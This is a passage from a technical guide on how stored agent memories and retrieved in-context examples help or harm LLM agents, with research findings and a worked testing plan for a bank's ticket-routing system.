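Adding all of the agent's past work to the database did worse than adding none of it on health records and driving, even though it provided over ten times as many examples. On intrusion detection the policies hardly differed, and the strict check led by three points, or 37 of 1,200 cases.

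With the coarse check, the agent's success rate on health records nearly doubled compared with the fixed database, even though at least 1,000 of the new examples were wrong. The check let in about 1,780 examples, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. Presumably the check removed the runs that had broken off without an answer, which are the worst examples to copy. On driving, however, the coarse check did worse than adding nothing.

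Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to *experience-following*, meaning that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. This is like the copying effect, except that the agent reproduces a whole program or path instead of a label. The pattern appeared with all three agents, and also with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task. The measurement slightly overstates the pattern because it compares running averages, and task similarity and output similarity can both rise just because the database is growing.

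An agent that follows its stored records also repeats the mistakes in them. The spread of these mistakes from stored records to new ones is called *error propagation*. To measure it on driving, Xiong and colleagues repeated each run with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with the true ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent added everything or used the coarse check. With the strict check, the agent started behind the error-free version and overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks. Xiong and colleagues also tested adding random errors to the starting records, and performance fell within 500 tasks even though the agent added no new records.

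### Deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for removing records. One deletes records that the retriever rarely returns. If $f_t(i)$ is the number of times the retriever has returned record $i$ by time $t$, the rule deletes the record when

$$f_t(i) - f_{t'}(i) \le \alpha$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous check. For health records, the check came every 200 tasks with $\alpha$ = 0, so a record had to appear in at least one prompt in that time to survive.

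The other rule deletes records that seem to do little good. It applies only after more than $n$ retrievals, and deletes the record when

$$\frac{1}{f_t(i)} \sum_{m=1}^{f_t(i)} \Phi(q_m, e_m) \le \beta$$

Here $q_m$ is the $m$-th task that used the record, $e_m$ is what the agent did, and $\Phi$ is a judge's score for the result. The same judge decided which records to add. For health records, $n$ was 5, and $\beta$ was 0.7 with the strict judge and 0.3 with the coarse one.

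| Judge | Records deleted | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Strict | Rarely retrieved | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Strict | Rarely useful | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Strict | Both rules | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Coarse | None | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
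| Coarse | Rarely retrieved | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
| Coarse | Rarely useful | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Coarse | Both rules | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |

(The paper's formula for the combination multiplies the two conditions, which would delete only records that meet both. But the combined databases are smaller than those under either rule alone, so the experiments evidently deleted records that met at least one.)

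Deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the databases by 60% to 85% and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. This rule would suit the bank less well. The bank can expect only two or three loan tickets in every 200, so many of its 12 loan records could go 200 tickets without appearing in a prompt. Over time, the rule would delete the records that are hardest to replace.

With the strict judge, deleting records by usefulness raised success on all three tasks, by up to 4.3 points, but with the coarse judge it lowered success on intrusion detection from 60.7% to 53.1%. A poor judge lets wrong records into the database and then also removes good ones.

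The gains with the strict judge came partly from removing records that were not necessarily wrong. Xiong and colleagues describe *misaligned experience replay*, in which a record's wording keeps matching new tasks that require a different action. For example, the retriever might keep returning the bank's record of closing an ordinary savings account when the new task is to close the account of a customer who has died. A check on entry can't catch such a record, because the agent handled the original task correctly.

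### Errors that return through written lessons

Besides raw records, many agents store general lessons that the model writes after a few tasks, such as "refund every charge that the customer lists". Later prompts include the lesson instead of the cases behind it. Extracting a lesson from one worked solution can help, but an agent's lessons affect how it handles later tasks, and it draws its next lessons from those tasks.

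Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two ways in which a bad lesson can last. In error propagation, the agent retrieves the lesson and follows it. In *error reproduction*, the agent writes the lesson again. If a clerk deletes the bank's refund lesson, the records of the refunds made under it remain, and the model may draw the same rule from them. For one round of lesson-writing, the probability that this happens and the new lesson enters the database is

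$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model is reading records made under a bad lesson, $\alpha$ the probability that it then writes another bad one, and $\eta$ the probability that the system stores it.

They tested three open models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory as it went, and then faced new tasks with the memory frozen. One of the methods was ExpeL, which keeps a list of rules drawn from past runs. These are success rates in per cent:

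| Memory | Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | Average of all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 72.7 | 40.6 |
| ExpeL | 7.2 | 96.7 | 45.0 |
| Raw records | 41.6 | 96.0 | 53.5 |
| Lessons | 42.7 | 92.7 | 49.0 |
| Raw records and lessons | 33.3 | 95.3 | 49.3 |
| Raw records, with temporary lessons | 54.7 | 97.3 | 59.9 |

ExpeL reduced Llama-4-Scout's successes on ALFWorld by three quarters but raised Gemma-4's success rate from 72.7% to 96.7%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Llama-4-Scout failed most of these tasks without ExpeL, so it had fewer good runs to learn from. It may also write worse rules. Developers can't assume that a method will be safe with one model because it worked with another.

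The evidence that error reproduction caused the losses is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged lessons associated with lower success, then checked whether lessons descended from flagged ones were flagged more often than others. They were in most of the six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson can also be flagged because the agent retrieves it for hard tasks, and the paper gives neither the group sizes nor a way to judge the uncertainty.

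Lessons can also deteriorate even when every record behind them is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had solved without memory. The model still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons in one pass, but when it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only ten after ten rounds. The starting score of 100% makes the decline look larger, since the experiment began with puzzles the model had already solved. On a wider set over ten runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5%.

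Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to the rewriting. The model merged lessons from unrelated kinds of puzzle, dropped the conditions under which a lesson held, and drew overly narrow lessons from repeated near-duplicates. Stronger models showed a similar pattern when they had full control of their own memory:

| Model | No memory (%) | Best score with memory (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
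| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Some of the decline is expected, because choosing the best of many scores favors lucky ones. But two of the models ended ten points below their own scores without memory.

Storing raw records indefinitely can also hurt performance. *Hippo* (2026) reports that when an agent kept accumulating experience without consolidating it, its early gains faded and it eventually performed worse than an agent with no memory.

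### Successful records that no longer apply

A correct, relevant record can still be harmful if the tools have changed since it was made. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents successful ALFWorld records that used an older command format. Qwen2.5-14B solved 72.4% of 134 tasks without retrieved records and 20.1% with them. The success rate fell from 87.3% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 78.4% to 59.7% for gpt-5.4-mini.

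Rewriting the outdated commands, which made up 19 of 877 lines, raised the smaller Qwen model's score to 82.1%, even with the prompts at their full length of about 15,000 tokens. Presumably most tasks need one of those commands. Cutting the prompts to 2,000 tokens raised the score only to 23.1%, so length was not the main problem. Records that the agent had collected under the current format did no harm, and the model scored 79.9% with them.

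In that test, the outdated commands didn't work. Changes that produce no error may be worse. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built small calendar, task and mail services and changed one detail between an agent's earlier task and its next one. For instance, they renamed the calendar's participants field from "attendees" to "guests". The agent used the old name, and the calendar accepted the request but ignored the unknown field. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the meeting, although the calendar entry had no participants.

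When the documentation didn't fully explain the tool, six models on average succeeded on 63% of tasks with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. With full documentation, models without experience succeeded on 88% to 100% of tasks, but those with outdated experience succeeded on only 26% to 49%, because they rarely looked anything up. Their success rate was 49% even when the tool's definition, in the same prompt, listed the new field. Outdated experience did more harm as the number of earlier tasks grew.

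The bank would face this problem whenever it changed a rule. After the Disputes team opened in March 2026, an agent with hundreds of its own records of sending unrecognised payments to Cards would probably keep sending those payments there, and each decision would become a new record with a recent date. The bank could then no longer use dates to tell which tickets followed the old rule.

Coding agents make related mistakes. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) looked at 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. Across five memory systems, it found 115 failures on these tasks in which the memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. For example, agents applied an old fix to the wrong component or extended it beyond what the task needed.

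### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check records before adding them | A reliable verdict on each task | Poor judges, and later changes to the tools or rules |
| Delete records that don't help | A reliable verdict and many retrievals per record | Hard tasks and rare kinds of case |
| Keep raw records but discard lessons | Enough good records and sometimes an extra model call | Mistakes in the raw records |
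| Tie each lesson to its evidence | An agent that can search its old runs | Large databases, and evidence that the agent misreads |
| Adapt records before reuse | A list of what has changed | Changes missing from the list, and long plans |

**Checking before adding.** It is hard to judge whether a run succeeded, since an agent's own report is almost worthless after a silent change. Xu and colleagues counted 348 failed runs in which the agent had full documentation but outdated experience, and in 347 of them the agent reported that it had done the task. A separate model can be a better judge. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons on WebShop, the success rate of an agent that stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to an agent that normally discarded its lessons lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so lessons that passed the screen did not help every system.

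*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a more direct test, which replays the decision that produced a candidate lesson before storing anything. The bank could do this only in a test copy of its systems, because it can't refund a real customer twice to compare the results. It can instead wait a month before adding a record. If nobody has reversed the refund or complained by then, the record is more likely to be right, although customers who receive too much seldom complain.

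*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, ReMe, with a deletion rule much like that of Xiong and colleagues. ReMe deletes a lesson that has been retrieved at least five times if no more than half of the tasks that used it succeeded. On a test of tool use, deleting these lessons raised the average success rate only from 45.0% to 45.2%, but it raised the chance that at least one of four attempts would succeed from 64.7% to 68.0%.

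A fixed threshold of one half can delete useful lessons when tasks are hard. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps, ReMe's smallest model succeeded less than a quarter of the time. A lesson that raised success on some group of tasks from 20% to 40% would be one of the best in the database, and the rule would still delete it. A fairer rule would compare the agent's success on the same tasks with and without each lesson, but that requires running some tasks twice.

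**Discarding lessons.** In the system that Wang and colleagues propose, the agent stores only raw records and outcomes. For each new task it can use similar records as they are, or have the model write temporary guidance about actions to imitate, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid. It picks the option $\mu$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{r}_\mu + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

$\hat{r}_\mu$ is the option's average reward on the $N$ most similar past tasks, with more weight on closer and more recent ones. $n_\mu$ is the number of those tasks that used the option. The square root favours options the agent has seldom tried, and $c$ sets how strongly. The reward is 1 for a success, minus 0.05 if the option took an extra model call.

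Discarding the guidance sets $\eta$ to zero, which seems to help. When the system stored its guidance instead, Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next lost only 3.3 points. The method still depends on knowing which tasks succeeded. It also doesn't remove mistakes from the raw records, so the bank's agent could retrieve the records of its £10 refunds and write the same bad advice each time.

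Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, keep the lessons from an agent's past runs but link each one to a summary of its run and to the full record. The agent sees all the lessons at the start. The prompt tells it to open the full record before acting if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed run.

They also measure benefit and harm separately. Let $B$ be 1 if the agent solves a task in most of three runs without memory, and $M$ be 1 if it solves the task with memory:

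$$\text{Gain} = P(M = 1 \mid B = 0), \qquad \text{Regression} = P(M = 0 \mid B = 1)$$

Regression was 6.5% with lessons alone and 4.5% with links to the evidence added, compared with 9.7% when the agent ran again without memory. Anyone who counts regressions needs such a rerun for comparison, or they will count chance failures against the memory. Success averaged 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with lessons alone and 90.2% with the evidence. Three earlier memory methods, including ExpeL, averaged between 80.3% and 81.7%, and their Regression was about as high as in the rerun or higher.

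A language model also compared 355 failures with successful runs of the same tasks in which the agent had no memory. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often an incorrect one. In one case, the agent followed a stored rule that a task with a lamp was complete once the object was beside the lit lamp, although the run that the rule came from contradicted it.

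The evidence links raised the cost per task by only 17%. But Lee and colleagues built each memory once and then froze it, so they did not test whether the links stop errors from building up over months of use. Every lesson must also fit in the prompt, which limits the size of the database.

Li and colleagues extended their rewriting of old commands into a procedure that also removes old instructions and shortens the records before reuse. It raised the two Qwen models to 81.3% and 93.3% on ALFWorld with about a tenth of the tokens. The procedure rewrites only the commands on a prepared list, so it misses any change that isn't listed. On travel planning, 6.4% of the larger model's plans were acceptable with adapted records, compared with 11.3% with full ones, probably because the shortened records lose the connections between distant steps.

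A language model can do the adapting when no such list exists. In ReMe, rewriting the retrieved lessons to suit the new task added 1.5 points. For silent changes, Xu and colleagues found that announcing the update barely helped. Having the agent read back the stored result after each action worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. For refunds, the extra calls seem worthwhile.

### When a fixed, checked database is better

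Letting a database grow is easiest to justify when the system can reliably learn whether each task succeeded. ReMe did better with a growing database than with a fixed one at all three model sizes. On AppWorld, the largest model scored 27.2% without memory, 31.5% with a fixed database and 42.0% with a growing one. On the other benchmark, it scored about 56% with either database. The fixed database was built from the model's own earlier attempts and checked only by a language model, so the result doesn't show that a growing database is better than one checked by people.

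ReMe's gain also depended on which lessons it stored. The smallest model scored 40.3% on the tool-use test with no memory, 40.8% when ReMe added lessons from every task, and 44.3% when it added lessons only from successful tasks.

Good fixed records can be very effective. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, gave a small open model, Ministral 3-8B, up to four records from a scripted expert and never updated them. Success on ALFWorld rose from 4.5% to 64.2%. The main weakness was coverage. On the harder kinds of task, the model succeeded 65.0% of the time when the database included such tasks and 7.1% when it held only easier ones. An agent's own work is a natural source for the missing kinds of case, and even failures can help. A version of the model trained to use retrieved records did better on a second attempt at ALFWorld when it could see its failed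 first attempt. On ScienceWorld, seeing the failed attempt made it do worse.

A very strong model may not need either kind of database. *REM* (2026) tested a fixed pool of experience with five coding models. The pool helped mid-range models and lowered the success of the strongest, although the comparison used only one run per model.

For the bank, the choice depends on how soon and how reliably it learns that the agent was wrong. It learns of a misrouted ticket when the receiving team reroutes it, so it could let routing records into the database after a week without a correction. The bank may never discover an excessive refund, so for refunds it should keep a fixed set of examples that a clerk has checked. The agent should write its refund records to a separate log, so that a mistaken refund doesn't automatically become an example for later ones. The clerk can then read a sample of the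 log each week and add the few records that show something new to the set.

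## Testing whether the examples make answers better and more consistent

Whether people or an agent fill the database, the bank has to find out how the examples affect its own answers. It can run the same tickets through the system several times, changing one thing at a time.

### The test tickets and the baseline

The bank needs about 200 recent tickets that are not in the database. A clerk can label them under the current rules in a little over three hours. Bodner also removed test texts that nearly matched a stored one, because a model could answer those by copying. If ticket 338 were in the test set and ticket 339, from the same customer, were in the database, the system would look better than it is.

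The bank should first test a baseline prompt that has no examples but has the same instructions and list of teams as the full prompt. It should run this baseline twice to see how many answers change by chance, as with the agents that ran again without memory. When Bodner re-sent identical requests, Jev kept its top answer for 96.8% to 100% of them.

The program should also count the answers it can't read, since examples can spoil an answer's format as well as its content. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, separated the two effects in models that classify pictures after seeing labelled ones. Two small models lost accuracy partly because over 90% of their outputs were no longer valid labels. Qwen2-VL-2B always gave a valid label, but its accuracy fell from 94% without examples to 44% with 16 correctly labelled ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5,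 a far stronger model, fell from 88% to 12% with four examples, though in a single run on at most 40 images. Only the baseline without examples showed that these models could do the task.

### Answers fixed and answers broken

Next, the bank runs the same tickets with retrieved examples and compares each ticket's two answers. An answer is *fixed* if it was wrong without the examples and is right with them, and *broken* if it was right without them and is wrong with them. The change in accuracy is the number fixed minus the number broken, divided by the number of tickets.

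On BANKING77, correct examples fixed 149 of Jev's 1,200 answers and broke 14, a net gain of 11.2 points. Compared with correct labels, wrong labels on the three nearest examples broke the 277 of 800 answers mentioned earlier and fixed nine. Bodner also published how each of those 800 requests came out under all three prompts, which allows a comparison with the baseline:

| Prompt | Right answers (of 800) | Fixed | Broken |
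|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 662 | – | – |
| Correct labels | 749 | 93 | 6 |
| Three nearest labels wrong | 481 | 45 | 226 |

Suppose that the nearest labels were wrong for a random third of the requests and correct for the rest. The examples would fix about 77 answers and break about 79, so accuracy would be almost the same as without them. They would be very useful on most requests and harmful on the others, but average accuracy would not show this. The list of broken answers would show which requests to check for wrong labels.

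That list applies only to the model that produced it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text to 500 exam questions. Different kinds of irrelevant text tended to affect the same questions (a correlation of 0.70), but the correlation between the questions affected in different model families was close to zero.

### Measuring consistency

To find out how much the answers depend on which tickets it happened to collect, the bank can rerun the test with a different random fifth of the 1,000 tickets removed each time. In each run, about 59% of the prompts will lose at least one of their four usual examples (1 − 0.8⁴), and the retriever will replace the missing examples with the next closest tickets.

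Two measures summarise the results for $n$ tickets and $m$ draws of the database. The *flip rate* is the share of tickets whose answers are not the same under every draw. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of draws that give the same answer, averaged over the tickets:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{a<b} \mathbf{1}[y_{ia} = y_{ib}]$$

Here $y_{ia}$ is the answer to ticket $i$ under draw $a$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. With three draws, each ticket has three pairs. These are invented results for ten tickets:

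| Ticket | Right team | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card is late | Cards | Cards | Cards | Cards | 3 |
| Card declined in a shop | Cards | Cards | Cards | Cards | 3 |
| Can't log in | Accounts | Accounts | Accounts | Accounts | 3 |
| Wants a joint account | Accounts | Accounts | Accounts | Accounts | 3 |
| Early loan repayment | Loans | Loans | Loans | Loans | 3 |
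| Late transfer to a friend | Transfers | Transfers | Accounts | Accounts | 1 |
| Forgotten PIN | Fraud | Cards | Fraud | Cards | 1 |
| Loan payment by credit card | Loans | Cards | Accounts | Loans | 0 |
| Unrecognised payment | Disputes | Cards | Cards | Cards | 3 |
| Late father's account | Bereavement | Accounts | Accounts | Accounts | 3 |

The answers to three of the ten tickets changed, so the flip rate is 30%. Of the 30 pairs of answers, 23 match, so pairwise agreement is 0.77. Accuracy is 60% under every draw, so someone who measured only accuracy might conclude that the draw makes no difference.

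The last two tickets each get the same wrong answer under every draw. Each draw contains plenty of old tickets about unrecognised payments that were sent to Cards, and none contains a bereavement ticket. Redrawing the database can't reveal a fault that all the draws share. A system that sent every ticket to Cards would have a flip rate of zero. The bank should therefore also report the share of tickets answered correctly under every draw, which is 50% here.

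The flip rate tends to rise with the number of draws, since each draw is another chance for the answer to change, so two flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of draws. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem.

The order of the examples needs a separate test. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of order from the effect of which examples are chosen. It defines a default order, such as alphabetical within each label, then either rearranges the same examples or changes the examples and keeps the order fixed. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) moves the examples to other places in the prompt and reports the share of answers that change, along with the gain or loss compared with using no examples. Tests of the bank should report both numbers too, because a change of layout can alter many answers without improving them.

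### Consistency in published tests

An early study of consistency concerned retrieved documents rather than examples. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, tested Atlas, a small language model that retrieves 20 passages for each question, here from Wikipedia. They asked for the same fact in several wordings, such as where a painter "passed away" or where her "life ended", and measured pairwise agreement between the answers:

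| Passages given to Atlas | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved separately for each wording | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| The same relevant passages for every wording | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| The same passages about another subject | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| The same random passages | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Keeping relevant passages fixed made Atlas's answers more consistent but not more accurate. Some answers still changed with the wording, even though the retrieved text stayed the same. When the fixed passages were irrelevant, the answers agreed about as often as with no passages. In the normal setup, Atlas got 80% of the facts right with the standard wording, but was right in every wording for only 42% of all the facts.

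The bank can use this design by rewording each test ticket, letting the retriever search again and counting how many answers change, then repeating the test with the original four examples held fixed. If most of the changes disappear in the second test, the retriever is the cause, but if they remain, a better retriever won't help.

More recent work has measured how much accuracy varies when the examples change. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that whether one example beats none can depend on which example it is. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, drew ten sets of examples for each task. Many of the test pictures contradicted what a model would expect, such as a peacock with three legs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the ten sets:

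| Task | Gemma-4-31B, no examples | Gemma-4-31B, 16 examples | Qwen3.5-27B, no examples | Qwen3.5-27B, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 42.0 | 76.4 ± 15.8 | 30.0 | 46.6 ± 18.4 |
| Colour | 84.3 | 93.9 ± 5.5 | 78.8 | 92.2 ± 8.9 |
| Shape | 94.2 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 82.3 | 98.9 ± 2.2 |
| Direction | 77.5 | 87.8 ± 8.5 | 28.3 | 72.8 ± 23.3 |
| Position of two objects | 74.2 | 73.4 ± 9.4 | 71.7 | 78.2 ± 11.3 |

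For Qwen3.5-27B, the average gain on the last task is 6.5 points, but the standard deviation is 11.3, so a test with a single set could easily have shown a loss. (Some of the spread is ordinary randomness in the models' outputs.)

In this experiment, every test picture shared the same ten sets, so a bad set lowered the whole average. A retriever picks different examples for each ticket. If the database changes, some tickets get better examples and others get worse ones, so much of the effect can cancel out in the average. A stable average is therefore weaker evidence of consistency for a retrieval system than for a fixed prompt, and the bank has to count how many individual tickets' answers flip.

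### Removing one example at a time

Once the bank has a list of broken answers, it can look for the example responsible for each one. The program reruns each of these tickets four times, leaving out a different example each time without replacing it. If the answer becomes right without ticket 212, a clerk should read that example. If no single removal corrects the answer, the examples may share the same fault, as they would if one clerk had mislabelled a whole subject or if three of them were near-duplicates.

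Running this test on every stored ticket would take a lot of work and reveal little about most of them. The prompts for the 200 test tickets hold 800 examples in total, and the database holds 1,000 tickets, so the average stored ticket appears less than once. Only the tickets that the retriever returns often appear enough times to judge, and these also do the most damage if they are wrong.

### Corrupting the labels on purpose

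The bank doesn't know how many of its labels are wrong, but it can measure how much additional errors would worsen the answers. Bodner advises teams to give 30% of their stored cases the label of a similar class and check whether the examples still beat the baseline. If 10% of the bank's labels are already wrong, corrupting a random 30% leaves about 37% wrong, so a milder test that corrupts only 10% is also useful.

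The milder test also suggests how much an audit could improve the score. Suppose that an extra 10% of wrong labels lowers the score by two points. In Bodner's data, the loss grew faster than the share of errors, so correcting the existing 10% would probably raise the score by less than two points.

### Shuffling the labels

A more drastic test is to shuffle the labels so that they are unrelated to the texts. If accuracy stays the same, the model is not using the content of the examples. It may still be getting the possible answers and their format from the examples, but a sentence in the instructions could provide both.

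Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of the same model on simple pictures, giving each 32 examples with shuffled labels. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 63.7% without examples and 63.4% with them, while the 235-billion-parameter version fell from 81.1% to 57.5%. The larger model did worse because it used the labels. A large drop in this test therefore suggests that the model can learn from the examples and that their labels need checking. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that models that process audio followed the required format as well with shuffled labels as with correct ones. On tasks with only two or four categories, the models took the list of labels and the format from the examples, but made little use of which recording went with which label.

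However, labels can affect a model's answers even when shuffling them barely changes its accuracy. Qwen2-VL-2B was about as accurate with shuffled labels as with correct ones, yet when the prompt held a single example, 83% of its answers repeated that example's label. With more examples, 35% to 42% repeated the last label, compared with 25% expected by chance. Rostami calls this share the *copy rate* and reports it alongside accuracy. The bank should also count how many individual answers change when it shuffles the labels.

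When the examples are retrieved, shuffling labels within a prompt changes nothing if all four examples are labelled Cards, so the program has to shuffle labels across the whole database. Even then, 61% of the Cards tickets would get the label Cards again, because 61% of all the labels are Cards. It is better to give every ticket the label of a team other than its own.

Rostami's remaining test replaces the class names with arbitrary words, so a model can do better than chance only by learning from the examples. With 16 examples, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 80% on this test and the 2B version reached 35%. The bank's closest equivalent is a local rule, such as sending forgotten PINs to the fraud team. If the prompt includes four correct examples of this rule and the model still answers Cards, the bank should state the rule in the instructions.

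### Results for small classes

As with the payday loans earlier, an average can stay stable while results for a small class get worse. In another of Bodner's tests, a program adjusted Jev's answers to fit its own estimate of how common each class was. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.1 points, but the share of cases Jev got right in the worst class (its recall) fell from 49.5% to 22.2%.

The bank should therefore list the fixed and broken answers for each team, and for groups of customers if it has the data. It should also measure each team's precision, meaning the share of tickets sent to that team that belong there, because a system could raise recall for Loans just by sending more tickets to Loans.

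A random sample of 200 tickets will contain only two or three about loans. The clerk should look for more, perhaps 30 for each small team, and leave these extra tickets out of the overall average, which they would distort. Even with 30 tickets, each one changes recall by more than three percentage points, so the report should give counts as well as percentages.

### How many tickets are enough

If the examples fix $F$ of $n$ answers and break $B$, the standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately

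$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{F + B - \frac{(F-B)^2}{n}}$$

If the examples fix the answers to 16 of 200 tickets and break the answers to eight, the gain is four percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4. The 90% interval runs from about zero to eight points, so the examples may help a lot or hardly at all.

Bodner drew many samples of 100 to 200 items from a larger set of results to find out how often they gave the right ranking. Jev with examples correctly scored above Jev without them in 79% to 97% of samples. When two designs differed by only about 0.8 points, the ranking was correct in 56% to 64% of samples, little better than chance. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each sample was part of the larger set that defined the right ranking.

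The bank would need roughly 7,700 tickets to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.8-point gap, if exactly one of the two designs is right on 8% of tickets. The bank would do better to choose the cheaper design. In Bodner's samples, the design that came out ahead was within a point of the best one 84% to 95% of the time.

The formula for the standard error assumes that tickets are independent, but a change in the examples often affects a whole class in the same way. To see how much this matters, Bodner took real differences between prompts and gave each class a random sign, so that the average effect was zero but the classes still differed. A test that ignored classes and was meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 38% to 46% of the time. Resampling whole classes instead of single items lowered this to between 8.5% and 8.8%, and a further correction for small numbers of classes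 brought it to about 5%.

These false alarms concern conclusions about classes in general. If the bank only wants to know whether examples help its present teams with their present mix of tickets, an interval based on individual tickets is reasonable. That interval is far too narrow for predicting results for the next team the bank opens, or for a year in which the mix changes. With only about seven teams, even the better methods are unreliable, and a table of fixed and broken answers for each team will be more informative than any single interval.

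When many variants are tested, some will also look better by chance. Early in the study, Bodner's screening rule had no minimum effect size and passed 12 of 53 edits that added no information. The bank should decide in advance what gain would justify maintaining the database, perhaps two points. It should also compare the retrieved examples with simpler alternatives, as well as with no examples. On Jev, retrieved examples beat a fixed set with one example per class by 3.2 points. They beat random examples with the same labels by only 1.8 points, which suggests that much of their benefit came from the labels narrowing down the likely answers.

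### Acting on the results

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The gain over the baseline is below the minimum, and shuffling the labels changes few answers | Drop the examples and put the format and local rules in the instructions |
| A fixed set of examples does as well as retrieved ones | Keep the fixed set and drop the retriever |
| Broken answers trace back to wrong or outdated labels | Repair the database |
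| Answers are wrong under every draw, and the right team has few or no stored cases | Add cases or describe the team in the instructions |
| Broken answers trace back to correctly labelled but poorly matched examples | Change the selection, or leave out examples below a similarity threshold |
| Answers flip between draws although the labels are right | Change the selection or state the rule that separates the teams |

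If several of these apply, the bank should repair the labels first, because wrong labels distort every comparison between selection methods. If the examples fix many answers but break nearly as many, the bank shouldn't drop them just because the average gain is small, since a few bad tickets may be causing the broken answers. If the gain is still below the minimum after the repair, the bank should stop using the examples.

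The bank should then repeat the test on new tickets, because the system will look better on the 200 tickets used to choose the repairs than on others. It also has to repeat the test, with examples included, whenever the supplier updates the model, because a test without examples can miss differences between versions. Without examples, Jev 1.14 gave the same answer as Jev 1.13 on 94% to 97% of items, but when the examples had wrong labels, it lost 3.7 points more than Jev 1.13.
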